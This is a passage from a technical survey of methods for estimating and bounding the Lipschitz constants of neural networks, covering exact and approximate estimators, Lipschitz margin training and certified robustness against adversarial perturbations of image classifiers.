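From this gap, More and colleagues derive a lower bound on $L$ that holds for any input distribution, without assuming isoperimetry. It grows as $n^{1/d}$, the same order that Wu, Huang and Zhang found for ordinary fitting without attacks. This growth is negligible in the high dimensions of real images. For MNIST, $60{,}000^{1/784}$ is about 1.014. When More and colleagues restrict the analysis to functions with small robust error, the bound does depend on the size of the attack.

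## How close the estimates come to the true constant

If a lower and an upper bound are close together, they determine the Lipschitz constant almost exactly. For most networks the bounds are far apart. On small networks, the constant can be computed exactly to show which bound is closer to the true value.

### Exact constants of small networks

Jordan and Dimakis computed exact local constants with LipMIP, an algorithm that turns the search for the steepest slope into a mixed-integer program. This is a problem of maximising a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. LipMIP has one such variable, $a$, for each ReLU: 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The unit multiplies its input by $a$ on the forward pass, and the chain rule multiplies the derivative by the same $a$ on the way back. Multiplication by a variable is not linear, but if a quantity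 $u$ lies between known limits $l$ and $h$, then $v = au$ is equivalent to the linear constraints

$$l a \le v \le h a, \qquad u - h(1-a) \le v \le u - l(1-a).$$

The first pair forces $v = 0$ when $a = 0$, and the second pair forces $v = u$ when $a = 1$. A standard solver then searches for the input and on/off pattern that maximise the gradient's norm. If the user stops it early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

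Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to evaluate seven other estimators. The simplest takes the largest gradient norm at randomly chosen points. LipLP is LipMIP with each $a$ allowed to take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier to solve and gives an upper bound. FastLip computes the range of inputs each unit can receive within the region and uses these ranges to bound the gradient. SeqLip, from Scaman and Virmaux, refines the layer product. For each pair of neighbouring weight matrices, it searches for the on/off pattern of the units between them that gives the largest stretch. A full search takes exponential time, and a quicker heuristic search can miss the worst pattern, so SeqLip's value is not always an upper bound.

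LipSDP also improves on the layer product by using the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) describes the method in general form. For two inputs, let $p_i$ be the difference between the values that reach unit $i$, and $q_i$ the difference after the ReLU. Then $q_i$ lies between 0 and $p_i$, so $q_i^2 \le p_i q_i$. LipSDP multiplies each of these inequalities by a non-negative weight, adds them, and searches for the weights that give the smallest bound on the output difference. The search is a semidefinite program, in which a matrix must have no negative eigenvalues.

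The function $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ from the earlier sections shows the gain. For two inputs that differ by $\Delta$, both units have $p_i = 3\Delta$. Adding their inequalities gives $q_1^2 + q_2^2 \le 3\Delta s$, where $s = q_1 + q_2$. The output difference is $q_1 - q_2$, and

$$(q_1 - q_2)^2 = 2(q_1^2 + q_2^2) - s^2 \le 6\Delta s - s^2 = 9\Delta^2 - (s - 3\Delta)^2 \le 9\Delta^2 .$$

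The bound is therefore 3, which is the true constant, while the layer product gives 6.

The test used two groups of networks. Networks in the first group had 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 units, and distinguished handwritten ones from sevens. For these, the target was the local Lipschitz constant within an L∞ distance of 0.1. Networks in the second group had ten inputs and learned synthetic data, and the target was the constant over the whole unit cube.

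| Estimator | Error, handwritten digits | Error, synthetic data | Seconds, digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at random points | −42% | −33% | 0.3 |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% | 21 |
| LipMIP | 0 | 0 | 69 |
| LipLP | +39% | +362% | 0.2 |
| FastLip | +63% | +388% | 0.002 |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% | 21 |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% | 0.02 |
| Layer product | +213% | +997% | under 0.001 |

The layer product was about three times the true constant in one group of networks and eleven times in the other. Some of this error comes from converting between norms, which multiplies the product by the square root of the number of inputs. Random sampling underestimated the constant by at least a third, even though these networks are tiny.

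No upper bound was best in both groups. LipLP and FastLip depend on the range of values that reaches each unit. Both did well on the digits, because in a small neighbourhood these ranges are narrow and few units can switch. Both did badly over the whole cube, where the ranges are wide. LipSDP and SeqLip compute a single global figure, so part of their error on the digits is the difference between a global and a local constant. LipSDP was the closest upper bound on the synthetic data, where the region was larger.

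The 60 hidden units of the digit networks have up to $2^{60}$ on/off patterns, yet LipMIP took only about a minute on average. The time varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation as large as the mean. Jordan and Dimakis don't expect the method to work for large image classifiers.

They also followed networks through training on synthetic data. The true constant rose during training, and the absolute errors of the estimators rose with it, so an estimator that is accurate on an untrained network may be poor on a trained one. They also used LipMIP to compare the true constant across training methods. In this one small experiment, adversarial training with FGSM kept the constant lowest, while a penalty on the squared weights left it higher than no penalty did. The second result is surprising, because smaller weights usually mean a smaller layer product.

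### Extrapolating from sampled gradients

CLEVER is meant to correct the underestimate that sampling produces. It draws many batches of random points around one input, computes the gradient norm of one class's lead over another at each point, and keeps the largest norm in each batch. If the gradient norm has a finite upper limit, the maxima of large batches approximately follow a reverse Weibull distribution, which is an extreme-value distribution. CLEVER fits this distribution to the maxima and uses its upper endpoint as the estimate. Dividing the lead at the input by this estimate gives a score meant to approximate the smallest distance at which an attack can succeed.

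Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018), in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, considered the CLEVER score accurate but thought it took too much computation to use as a training penalty, since it needs at least many tens of network evaluations per image. CLEVER looks less accurate in the comparison with LipMIP. On the digit networks, random sampling underestimated the constant by 42%, and CLEVER's extrapolation reduced the error only to 37%, which makes the resulting radius about 59% too large. On the synthetic data, CLEVER overestimated the constant, so a fixed safety factor would not correct its errors.

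Gradient masking can make the error much worse. Suppose a network has one input, and its margin is 1 for $x < 0.1$, falls linearly to $-1$ between 0.1 and 0.1002, and stays there. The slope is $-10{,}000$ on that stretch and zero elsewhere. If CLEVER samples between $-0.2$ and 0.2, each point has a 1 in 2,000 chance of landing on the stretch, so a thousand points all miss it about 61% of the time. Every sampled gradient is then zero, which leaves nothing to extrapolate from, and the network looks perfectly robust at $x = 0$, although an adversarial example lies just beyond 0.1. Extreme-value theory can estimate the tail of a distribution only from samples that reach into it, so it cannot detect a steep region that no sample has hit. A defence that flattens gradients at most points but leaves sharp steps between them therefore raises the CLEVER score without making the network safer.

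### Large networks

Finlay and colleagues compared upper and lower bounds on the Lipschitz constants of CIFAR classifiers with 9 to 34 layers. The upper bounds, which multiply together a bound for each layer, ranged from $10^{12}$ to $10^{23}$. The lower bounds were the largest Jacobian norms on test images. They report that these were below 10, but their tables list 11.7 and 13.7 for two networks trained without any defence.

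Some published layer products are not valid upper bounds because they ignore batch normalisation, which rescales each feature between layers and so multiplies the weight matrix by a further scaling matrix. Finlay and colleagues found that only one of four methods from 2017 and 2018 that penalise layer norms accounted for this scaling. Other products are looser than they need to be. Luo and colleagues point out that the sigmoid, an S-shaped activation function, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/4, where earlier work had used 1. For ten sigmoid layers, this correction shrinks the bound by a factor of about a million.

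The widest gap comes from Khromov and Singh, who trained a ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet. Its layer product exceeded the largest sampled Jacobian norm by about 40 orders of magnitude. The product was already around $10^{27}$ before training.

The size of the gap doesn't show which bound is far from the true constant, but several checks suggest it is the layer product. In the first, Khromov and Singh used a problem small enough to search thoroughly, training a network with two inputs on 45 points from three classes. The largest Jacobian norm at the training points was 135.8, and the layer product was 389.1. Evaluating the norm at a million points across the whole region gave a maximum of 144.2, only 6% above the estimate from the training points. The steepest slopes lay near the decision boundary, and training points lay close to it.

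For ImageNet, they took the 1,000 training images with the highest Jacobian norms in a ResNet18, averaged every pair of them, and measured the norm at each average. The distribution of norms shifted upwards by less than a factor of two. This is good evidence about inputs between real images, but it leaves out most of the input space. The true global constant could be much larger because of high norms in a region far from any image, where no attacker could exploit them.

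Tighter upper bounds can show how loose the layer product is without relying on sampling. Xu and Sivaranjani generated random networks with 70 layers of 60 units each. For one of them, the layer product was $7.4 \times 10^{13}$, while a version of LipSDP that splits the network into blocks of ten layers gave 1,760. Both are valid upper bounds, so the product was at least 40 billion times the true constant. The networks were untrained, but this shows that depth alone can make the product useless. Tsuzuku and colleagues found a much narrower gap in networks trained with Lipschitz margin training, which includes the bound in its objective.

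The two bounds can also change at very different rates. Over the last 30 of the ResNet50's 90 rounds of training, the trends fitted by Khromov and Singh imply that the layer product grew about twentyfold, while the largest sampled norm grew by about a fifth. In untrained networks with two to five hidden layers, adding layers raised the product but lowered the sampled norm. Ranking networks by layer product can therefore reverse their order by measured sensitivity.

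On the full ImageNet training set, the first-order estimate requires about 1.2 million Jacobians, each with 1,000 rows and 150,528 columns. Khromov and Singh estimate that this takes almost as much computation as training the network. Smaller samples give lower values. For the ResNet18, estimates from 50,000 images were on average 21% lower than those from the full set, and estimates from 200,000 images were 11% lower.

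### Output differences and derivatives on the same networks

Khromov and Singh also compared the zeroth-order and first-order estimates. Their first test used a fully connected network and MNIST1D, a dataset of 4,000 short signals. They computed the zeroth-order estimate over all of the roughly eight million pairs of training inputs, and the first-order estimate at each training input.

| Rounds of training | Largest Jacobian norm | Largest difference quotient |
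|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1.34 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 5.78 | 4.26 |
| 10,000 | 9.93 | 6.36 |
| 50,000 | 19.39 | 8.84 |

Both estimates are lower bounds, so the larger one is closer to the true constant. The Jacobian norm was larger at every stage, and by the end it was more than twice the quotient. Most pairs of training inputs are far apart, so a short steep stretch between them adds little to the average slope that the quotient measures.

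Their second test used nearby pairs. They trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and attacked every training image with 1,000 steps of PGD within an L2 distance of 0.5. The quotient between each image and its attacked version came much closer to the first-order estimate. In six networks of different widths, the largest quotient was 17% to 21% below the largest Jacobian norm at the original images. Computing the Jacobian at the attacked images instead raised or lowered the estimate by at most 6%.

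The zeroth-order estimate is weak mostly because of the choice of pairs. Even the attacked pairs may understate the true constant, because PGD maximises the loss rather than the quotient. Both tables come from single training runs, and neither covers a network of ImageNet size.

The CIFAR-10 figures are also relevant to the law of robustness, under which larger networks can fit their data more smoothly. The largest Jacobian norm was 148 in the narrowest network, rose to 756 at twice that width, and fell to 106 at eight times that width. The peak was close to the width where the network has about as many parameters as there are training images. Narrower networks can have a small constant because they can't fit the data closely, while wider ones can have a small constant because they can fit it smoothly.

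### Measured sensitivity and robust accuracy

Yang and colleagues used a difference quotient to compare training methods. Around each of $n$ test inputs $x_i$, they searched for the nearby input $x_i'$ with the largest quotient, and then averaged the results:

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{\lVert x_i' - x_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \frac{\lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert_1}{\lVert x_i - x_i' \rVert_\infty} .$$

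The search works like PGD, with ten steps of size $\epsilon/5$, but each step follows the gradient of the quotient instead of the loss. This avoids the problem of distant pairs. The search may still miss the worst neighbour, so each term is a lower bound on a local constant. Averaging the terms also hides the most sensitive inputs.

The table lists this figure alongside robust accuracy under ten-step PGD. Local linearity regularisation penalises the error of the loss's linear approximation near each input. TRADES, which is related to adversarial training, adds a penalty with an adjustable weight for differences between the predictions for an image and for its altered copy.

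| Training method | CIFAR-10: quotient | CIFAR-10: robust accuracy | Restricted ImageNet: quotient | Restricted ImageNet: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 426 | 0% | 32,229 | 8% |
| Local linearity regularisation | 95 | 22% | 4,796 | 53% |
| Gradient regularisation | 29 | 21% | 887 | 62% |
| Adversarial training | 26 | 44% | 288 | 82% |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 28 | 44% | 2,145 | 80% |
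| TRADES, weight 6 | 13 | 49% | 201 | 82% |

Overall, ordinary training gives by far the highest quotients and the lowest robust accuracy. Among the other methods, however, the quotient predicts robust accuracy poorly. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and adversarial training differ by less than 10% in the quotient but by a factor of two in robust accuracy. On Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with weight 1 has more than twice the quotient of gradient regularisation, yet its robust accuracy is 18 points higher.

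One reason is that the quotient leaves out the margin, which also affects robustness. Lowering the quotient too far can reduce accuracy. In the smaller of two networks for handwritten digits, TRADES with weight 6 had a quotient of 2.9 and a robust accuracy of 93.7%, while adversarial training had a quotient of 8.8 and a robust accuracy of 97.2%. TRADES's accuracy on unaltered digits also dropped, from over 99% to 97.5%.

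### Certified local bounds

Sampling and searching give only lower bounds on a network's sensitivity. Xu and Sivaranjani's algorithm, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, gives an upper bound for the neighbourhood of one input. It adapts LipSDP to solve one small optimisation problem per layer instead of a single large one, so computing time grows in proportion to depth. At each layer, it first bounds how sensitive each unit's input is to the network's input. Multiplying this bound by the radius of the neighbourhood gives the range of values that can reach the unit. A ReLU's slope is 1 if it receives only positive values and 0 if it receives only negative values, so only the remaining units need the full range from 0 to 1. These narrower slope ranges tighten the bound for the next layer.

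The bound is exact in a small enough neighbourhood. For a random network with five layers, the layer product was 67 and the Jacobian norm at the centre was 0.235. The certified bound was 9.2 for a radius of 1, 0.95 for a radius of 0.04, and 0.235 for a radius of 0.0016. The norm at the centre is a lower bound on the local constant, so the true constant at the smallest radius is 0.235. With 30 layers, the bound was still about 85,000 at a radius of 0.2, although the norm at the centre was 0.0015. The bound may be less loose than this gap suggests, because the network may be steeper elsewhere in the neighbourhood.

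Xu and Sivaranjani then applied the method to two networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. Both had three hidden layers of 128 units and were at least 98% accurate, but one had ordinary training and the other was trained with Jacobian regularisation. The table gives the average certified bound at 20 inputs and the share of test images each network got wrong under an L2 PGD attack of the same radius.

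| Radius | Bound, ordinary | Bound, regularised | Failures, ordinary | Failures, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/8 | 78.6 | 58.3 | 2.94% | 2.26% |
| 1/32 | 56.8 | 49.8 | 2.11% | 1.94% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The regularised network has the smaller bound and the lower failure rate at every radius, but the sizes of these differences do not match. At a radius of 1/256, the bounds differ by a factor of 2.4, but the failure rates hardly differ because such a small attack causes very few errors beyond those the networks already make. At 1/2, the largest radius, the failure rates differ by a factor of 2.3 and the bounds by only 1.3. Each network's bound at this radius is practically the same at all 20 inputs, so it no longer contains any local information.

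For the regularised network, the layer product was 236, and the margin certificate based on it gave an average certified radius of 0.0020. Local bounds raised the average about sixfold, to 0.0122. The network's true robustness lies between these certified values and the attack-based estimates, which are much larger. At a radius of 0.5, about 40 times the average from the local bounds, PGD left about 96% of test images correctly classified.

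These comparisons show that low sensitivity and robustness tend to occur together, but not that one causes the other. A training method changes a network's margins, curvature and accuracy along with its Lipschitz constant, and any of these could account for part of the difference in robustness. Adversarial training, in particular, optimises a network to resist the kind of attack that Yang and colleagues used in the test. To isolate the effect of sensitivity, an experiment has to penalise it directly and keep the rest of the training the same.

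### Which estimates suit training

A training penalty needs an estimate that is quick enough to compute for every batch and has a usable derivative with respect to the weights. Difference quotients, Jacobian norms and layer products meet both conditions, although they are among the less accurate estimates. The closed-form version of ECLipsE-Gen-Local might also meet them. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests, it took less than four seconds even for the largest network, which had 70 layers of 120 units, but its bounds were much looser than those of the slower versions.

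| Estimator | Type of bound | Cost | Differentiable in training | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference quotient | Lower | Two network runs per pair, more with a search | Yes | Averages the slope between the two points |
| Jacobian norm at sampled inputs | Lower | Several backward passes per input | Yes, using second derivatives | Misses steep places between samples |
| CLEVER | Neither | Many gradients per input | Too expensive in practice | Extrapolates from samples that may miss steep places |
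| Layer product | Upper, for all inputs | One norm per layer, no data | Yes | Assumes that the worst directions of all layers line up |
| SeqLip | Upper if the search is complete | Exponential in width, unless heuristic | Not in its usual form | Treats each pair of layers separately |
| LipSDP | Upper, for all inputs | One large semidefinite program | Not directly, needs a solver | Allows combinations of slopes that no input produces |
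| ECLipsE-Gen-Local | Upper, within a neighbourhood | One small problem per layer | In principle, in the closed-form version | Slope ranges become too wide in large neighbourhoods |
| LipMIP | Exact, or upper if stopped early | Exponential in the worst case | No | None if the solver finishes |

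## Lipschitz margin training and its certificates

Tsuzuku and colleagues designed Lipschitz margin training (LMT) to enlarge certified radii. LMT builds the margin certificate into the training loss and bounds the network's Lipschitz constant by the product of its layers' Lipschitz constants. This bound is loose, but it is differentiable and takes little compute.

### The loss

The margin certificate guarantees that no input change smaller than $c$ can alter a correct prediction if the margin is at least $\sqrt{2}\,cL$. In LMT, the user chooses $c$. At each training step, the algorithm estimates $L$ from the current weights, adds $\sqrt{2}\,cL$ to every logit except the correct one, and computes the usual cross-entropy loss from the altered logits. The correct class has the highest altered logit only if the input's certified radius is at least $c$. Since training aims to classify as many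 training inputs correctly as possible, using the altered logits makes it aim to certify as many as possible at radius $c$.

For example, take an input with logits $(4, 1, 0)$, where the first class is correct, and let $L = 2$ and $c = 0.5$. The offset is $\sqrt{2} \cdot 0.5 \cdot 2 = 1.414$, so the wrong logits become 2.414 and 1.414, and the loss rises from about 0.07 to 0.25. The correct class still has the largest logit because the certified radius, $3/(2\sqrt{2}) = 1.06$, exceeds the target of 0.5. With $c = 2$, the offset would be 5.66, which would raise both wrong logits above the correct one. The loss would then be about 3.0, even though the network classifies the input correctly.

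Since $L$ depends on the weights, gradient descent can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing $L$. In the example with $c = 0.5$, reducing $L$ by 0.1 without changing the logits lowers the loss by about 0.015. Scaling up the logits never changes a certified radius. It raises the loss for an input that misses the target, because the correct class's shortfall grows in proportion, but lowers the loss for an input that already meets the target.

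A larger $c$ requires a smoother network. If $c$ is extremely large, the best solution is a constant function, whose output no attack can change but which cannot distinguish between classes. The offset applies only during training. Afterwards the network predicts from its ordinary logits, and $L$ has to be computed only once.

### Computing the bound during training

Three rules build a bound for the whole network out of bounds for its parts. If $f$ and $g$ have Lipschitz constants of at most $L_1$ and $L_2$, then

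- applying one after the other gives at most $L_1 L_2$,
- adding their outputs gives at most $L_1 + L_2$,
- concatenating their outputs gives at most $\sqrt{L_1^2 + L_2^2}$.

For constants of 3 and 4, the three rules give 12, 7 and 5. The third rule holds because the squared length of a concatenated vector is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts. The rules can be applied repeatedly from input to output, so they cover networks with branches and skip connections as well as plain chains.

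Lipschitz margin training needs the spectral norm of each linear layer. A convolution is linear, but its full matrix has 4.3 billion entries for a 32-by-32 image with 64 channels in and out. Rearranging the kernel gives a much smaller matrix, but its norm may be lower than the convolution's because the windows overlap. When a 3-by-3 kernel moves one pixel at a time, each input value enters up to nine windows, so the convolution's norm can be up to $\sqrt{9} = 3$ times as large.

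Power iteration avoids this problem because it only needs to run the layer, not write out its matrix. For each linear layer, LMT keeps a vector $u$ from the previous training step, rescales it to length 1 and passes it through the layer. The length of the output is the estimate of the spectral norm. Backpropagation then gives the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$, which points in the same direction as $W^\top W u$ and becomes the next $u$. The weights change only slightly between training steps, so one iteration per step is enough to keep $u$ up to date. The extra computation is about the same as adding one example to each batch.

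Batch normalisation multiplies each feature by $\gamma/\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}$, where $\gamma$ is a learned weight, $\sigma^2$ is a running average of the feature's variance and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. This scaling is also linear, so LMT can treat a convolution and the normalisation after it as one layer. During training, batch normalisation uses the variance of the current batch, but Tsuzuku and colleagues found that a bound based on the running average regularises the network effectively.

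Power iteration can get stuck when applied to a normalisation layer by itself. Suppose the layer multiplies two features by 2 and 1, so that $u$ settles on $(1, 0)$. If training later changes the factors to 1 and 3, $u$ stays at $(1, 0)$, and the estimate is 1 although the norm is 3. To prevent this, Tsuzuku and colleagues perturb $u$ slightly at every step.

Power iteration also approaches the spectral norm from below, because no vector of length 1 can be stretched by more than the norm. A slight underestimate does no harm in training but would invalidate a certificate, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to the estimate for certification. With a single random start, the corrected value is guaranteed only about a 20% chance of being an upper bound. Taking the largest value from 128 starts reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion. Alternatively, a full singular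 value decomposition can be used to compute the norm.

### Results on digits and house numbers

Tsuzuku and colleagues first tested LMT on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits. The median certified radius was 0.012 after ordinary training and 1.02 after LMT. DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest adversarial example, fooled the ordinary network at a median distance of 0.97, slightly less than the LMT network's median certified radius. A radius above 1 also rules out every one-pixel attack, since turning one pixel from black to white changes the image by an L2 distance of 1.

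Kolter and Wong had certified the same network with a method that needs much more computation, and it protected over 94% of the digits against L∞ changes of up to 0.1. LMT's guarantee covers L∞ changes only up to 0.036, because changing all 784 pixels by that amount already reaches its L2 radius of 1.02. Kolter and Wong's guarantee is weaker than LMT's in L2, where it covers all changes only up to 0.1.

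The certificate has three sources of slack, and the table shows a typical size for each. A value of 1 would mean no slack.

| Ratio | Ordinary training | LMT |
|---|---|---|
| Computed bound to global Lipschitz constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global to local Lipschitz constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| DeepFool's distance to radius from local constant | 1.82 | 1.15 |

In the ordinary network, almost all of the slack came from the computed bound, and LMT removed most of it. The individual ratios are approximate because Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated the true constants from sampled gradients. The overall figure for the LMT network is more reliable. The distance to the adversarial examples DeepFool found was a median of 1.72 times the certified radius. The true slack may be smaller, since a stronger attack could find closer adversarial examples.

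For a larger test, they trained a 16-layer wide residual network on SVHN, the house-number dataset, and compared LMT with three other penalties. Weight decay penalises the squared weights. Spectral norm regularisation penalises the spectral norm of each layer. Parseval networks, which Cissé and colleagues introduced, penalise

$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert W^\top W - I \rVert_F^2 ,$$

which is zero only if every singular value of $W$ is 1. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a review of networks with bounded Lipschitz constants, show that with a suitable step size, each gradient step on this penalty changes a singular value $s$ to $1.5s - 0.5s^3$. A value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Only a few such steps are affordable after each weight update, so the matrices come close to the target without reaching it.

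The table gives accuracy on unaltered pictures and under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for small adversarial changes by numerical optimisation.

| Method | Unaltered | L2 size 0.2 | L2 size 0.5 | L2 size 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm regularisation | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
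| LMT | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

LMT lowered clean accuracy by about two percentage points but more than doubled robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.5. The two penalties designed to control sensitivity did no better than weight decay. The attack ran for 100 iterations from a single starting point, so a stronger attack might lower all of the robust accuracy figures.

Tsuzuku and colleagues give two reasons for the difference. LMT enlarges the margins, which the other methods leave to the ordinary loss. It also includes batch normalisation in the bound, and a penalty on the weights that ignores batch normalisation achieves little. If the penalty halves the weights of a convolution, the standard deviation of its output also halves. Batch normalisation divides by that standard deviation, so the penalty falls but the network computes almost exactly the same function. The experiment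 changed both factors at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The certificates were much weaker on this network. At size 0.5, the attack failed on more than half of the pictures, but the median certified radius was only about 0.03. With a modified architecture and $c = 0.1$, the median rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy dropped to 86%.

### Does the bound stay loose?

The layer product of an ordinary ImageNet network can exceed the largest measured slope by 40 orders of magnitude, so it may seem pointless to penalise it. But this figure comes from a network whose training did not penalise the product. The product depends on how a network computes a function as well as on the function itself, and the same function usually has many possible sets of weights. The earlier example $\mathrm{ReLU}(3x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x-3)$ has a true constant of 3 and a layer product of 6. The same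 function can be written as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(3 - \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - 3x)\big),$$

and in this form its layer product is $3 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 3$, which is exact.

Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, argue that penalising the layer product during training makes it tight in networks with more parameters than they need. They prove this for a chain of square matrices whose product is the identity, with no activation functions between them. The true constant of such a chain is 1, but its layer product can be far larger. For example, if one matrix multiplies two coordinates by 10 and 0.1, and the next undoes this, the layer product is 100. The layer product is smallest exactly when every matrix stretches all directions equally, and it then equals the true constant.

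There is no such theorem for ReLU networks, but they have a similar freedom. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number changes the layer product but not the function. Kuang and colleagues used this to tighten the bound for a trained digit classifier. Searching for the best rescaling reduced the layer product from 26.8 to 21.9 in half a minute. ECLipsE, a semidefinite method related to LipSDP, reached 17.9 in almost five minutes, so rescaling alone achieved more than half of that improvement.

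The architecture limits how small the layer product can be. In a plain ReLU network with one hidden layer, the layer product is at least the sum of the kink sizes. The example function has two kinks of size 3, so no network of this type can compute it with a layer product below 6. The exact version needs two hidden layers.

Kuang and colleagues also trained digit classifiers under ten caps on the Lipschitz constant, from 10 to 100. Their method adds a multiple of the layer product to the loss and regularly raises or lowers that multiple, depending on whether the product is above or below the cap. They replaced ReLU with the pair $(\cos x, \sin x)$, whose derivative, $(-\sin x, \cos x)$, has length 1 everywhere, so this activation never flattens the function. With this activation, the method had the lowest training loss of the six they compared at seven of the ten caps. With ReLU, penalising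 the layer product gave a slightly lower loss than Sandwich, an architecture based on LipSDP, at caps of about 60 and above, but a loss 7.5 times higher at a cap of 10.

This supports using the layer product, but only on an easy dataset, where every method classified at least 98% of test images correctly. The LMT measurements are more direct evidence that the bound tightens, because the ratio of the bound to the estimated constant fell from 39.9 to 1.42. The weak certificates on SVHN suggest that the effect is smaller in deeper networks.

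### Training with tighter bounds

Replacing the layer product with a better bound also reduces the slack. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, used LipSDP. Its semidefinite program does not fit into ordinary gradient descent, so they kept two copies of the weights. Gradient descent adjusted one copy to lower the training loss, a semidefinite solver adjusted the other to lower the Lipschitz bound, and a penalty on the difference pulled them together. These steps repeated until the copies matched.

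They first had to correct LipSDP. Its most accurate published variant included extra terms for pairs of units, and they found a small network with a Lipschitz constant of about 1 for which this variant would certify any bound, however close to zero. The version with one weight per unit, described in the previous section, is valid.

Their main test was a digit classifier with one hidden layer of 50 units.

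| Training | Test accuracy | Lipschitz bound | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.65% | 96.6 | 56 s |
| Weight decay | 90.58% | 9.49 | 57 s |
| LipSDP penalty | 96.45% | 8.74 | 2,566 s |

The LipSDP penalty reduced the bound by a factor of eleven with almost no loss of accuracy, while weight decay lowered accuracy by six points to reach a similar bound. But training with the penalty took 45 times as long, even though the network was small and the images were shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. Pauli and colleagues tested robustness only against random noise, which is much weaker than an attack.

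ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, tried to make such training scale to ImageNet. Their fast method rests on a theorem that the LipSDP bound equals the product of the layers' spectral norms. This can't be true in general, because for the example function LipSDP gives 3 and the product is 6. The fast method is therefore better understood as a penalty on the layer product. It trained an 18-layer ImageNet network to 63% accuracy with a reported bound of about 65,000. With a bound of that size, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 0.0001.

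Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, developed a bound that needs no solver, using the identity $\mathrm{ReLU}(t) = \tfrac{1}{2}t + \tfrac{1}{2}|t|$. In the example function, the linear halves are $\tfrac{3}{2}x$ and $\tfrac{3}{2}x - \tfrac{3}{2}$. Their difference is constant, so only the absolute values remain. These have weights half as large, which reduces the product of the norms from 6 to 3. For deeper networks, the method combines the linear parts of neighbouring layers before taking norms, which captures some of the cancellation between layers. On their CIFAR-10 network, the average bound on the difference between two logits was 11.3, compared with 93.5 for the layer product.

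Their loss is the cross-entropy plus a penalty on small certified radii. The penalty applies only to inputs that the network already classifies correctly, and uses a separate Lipschitz bound for each pair of classes. They compared their method with GloRo, a descendant of LMT by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson. GloRo keeps the wrong logits unchanged and adds one extra class, whose logit is the runner-up's plus $\sqrt{2}\,cL$. An input is certified if the extra class does not have the largest logit. For the logits $(4, 1, 0)$ with $L = 2$ and $c = 0.5$, the GloRo loss is 0.24, almost the same as the LMT loss. Tiny-ImageNet, in the last row of the table, consists of small photographs in 200 classes.

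| Dataset and radius | GloRo: clean | GloRo: certified | Fazlyab and colleagues: clean | Fazlyab and colleagues: certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 1.58 | 92.9% | 50.1% | 96.3% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 77.0% | 58.4% | 74.8% | 64.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 36/255 | 35.5% | 22.4% | 24.0% | 18.0% |

The tighter bound helped on the first two datasets but not on the third. On Tiny-ImageNet, the new network withstood a PGD attack of the same size on nearly every image it classified correctly, but it classified too few correctly. Its accuracy was 24% without the attack and 23% with it. On the digits, PGD left 88% of answers correct, so even the improved certificate may have missed robust predictions on up to a quarter of the test images.

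### Networks built to be 1-Lipschitz

With a penalty, training determines the value of $L$. Many later methods limit it in advance by building every layer so that it cannot increase distances. The network then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and the certified radius is the margin divided by $\sqrt{2}$. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network has a margin of 10.2, which falls to zero at a distance of about 0.07 from the image. A 1-Lipschitz network has a far smaller margin, but its certified radius is about 0.24.

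Orthogonal matrices are the usual building blocks, because they preserve the length of every vector. One way to construct them is to compute the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^\top$, which is orthogonal for any square matrix $\theta$, so gradient descent can change $\theta$ freely. In two dimensions, the result is a rotation, and $\theta$ determines the angle. Other designs, such as AOL (almost-orthogonal layers), rescale the columns of an ordinary matrix so that its norm is at most 1.

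The ReLU activation function can also shrink the margins. It sets negative values to zero, which removes differences between inputs, and over many layers the network's slope can fall far below the bound. Many 1-Lipschitz networks therefore use MaxMin, which sorts values in pairs, larger first. This only reorders the values, so it preserves the length of the vector.

Since $L$ is fixed, the loss only has to produce large margins, and most designs do this with some form of the LMT offset. EMMA adjusts the offset for each input according to which wrong class is closest. Logit annealing shifts the emphasis of training away from inputs whose margin is already large enough.

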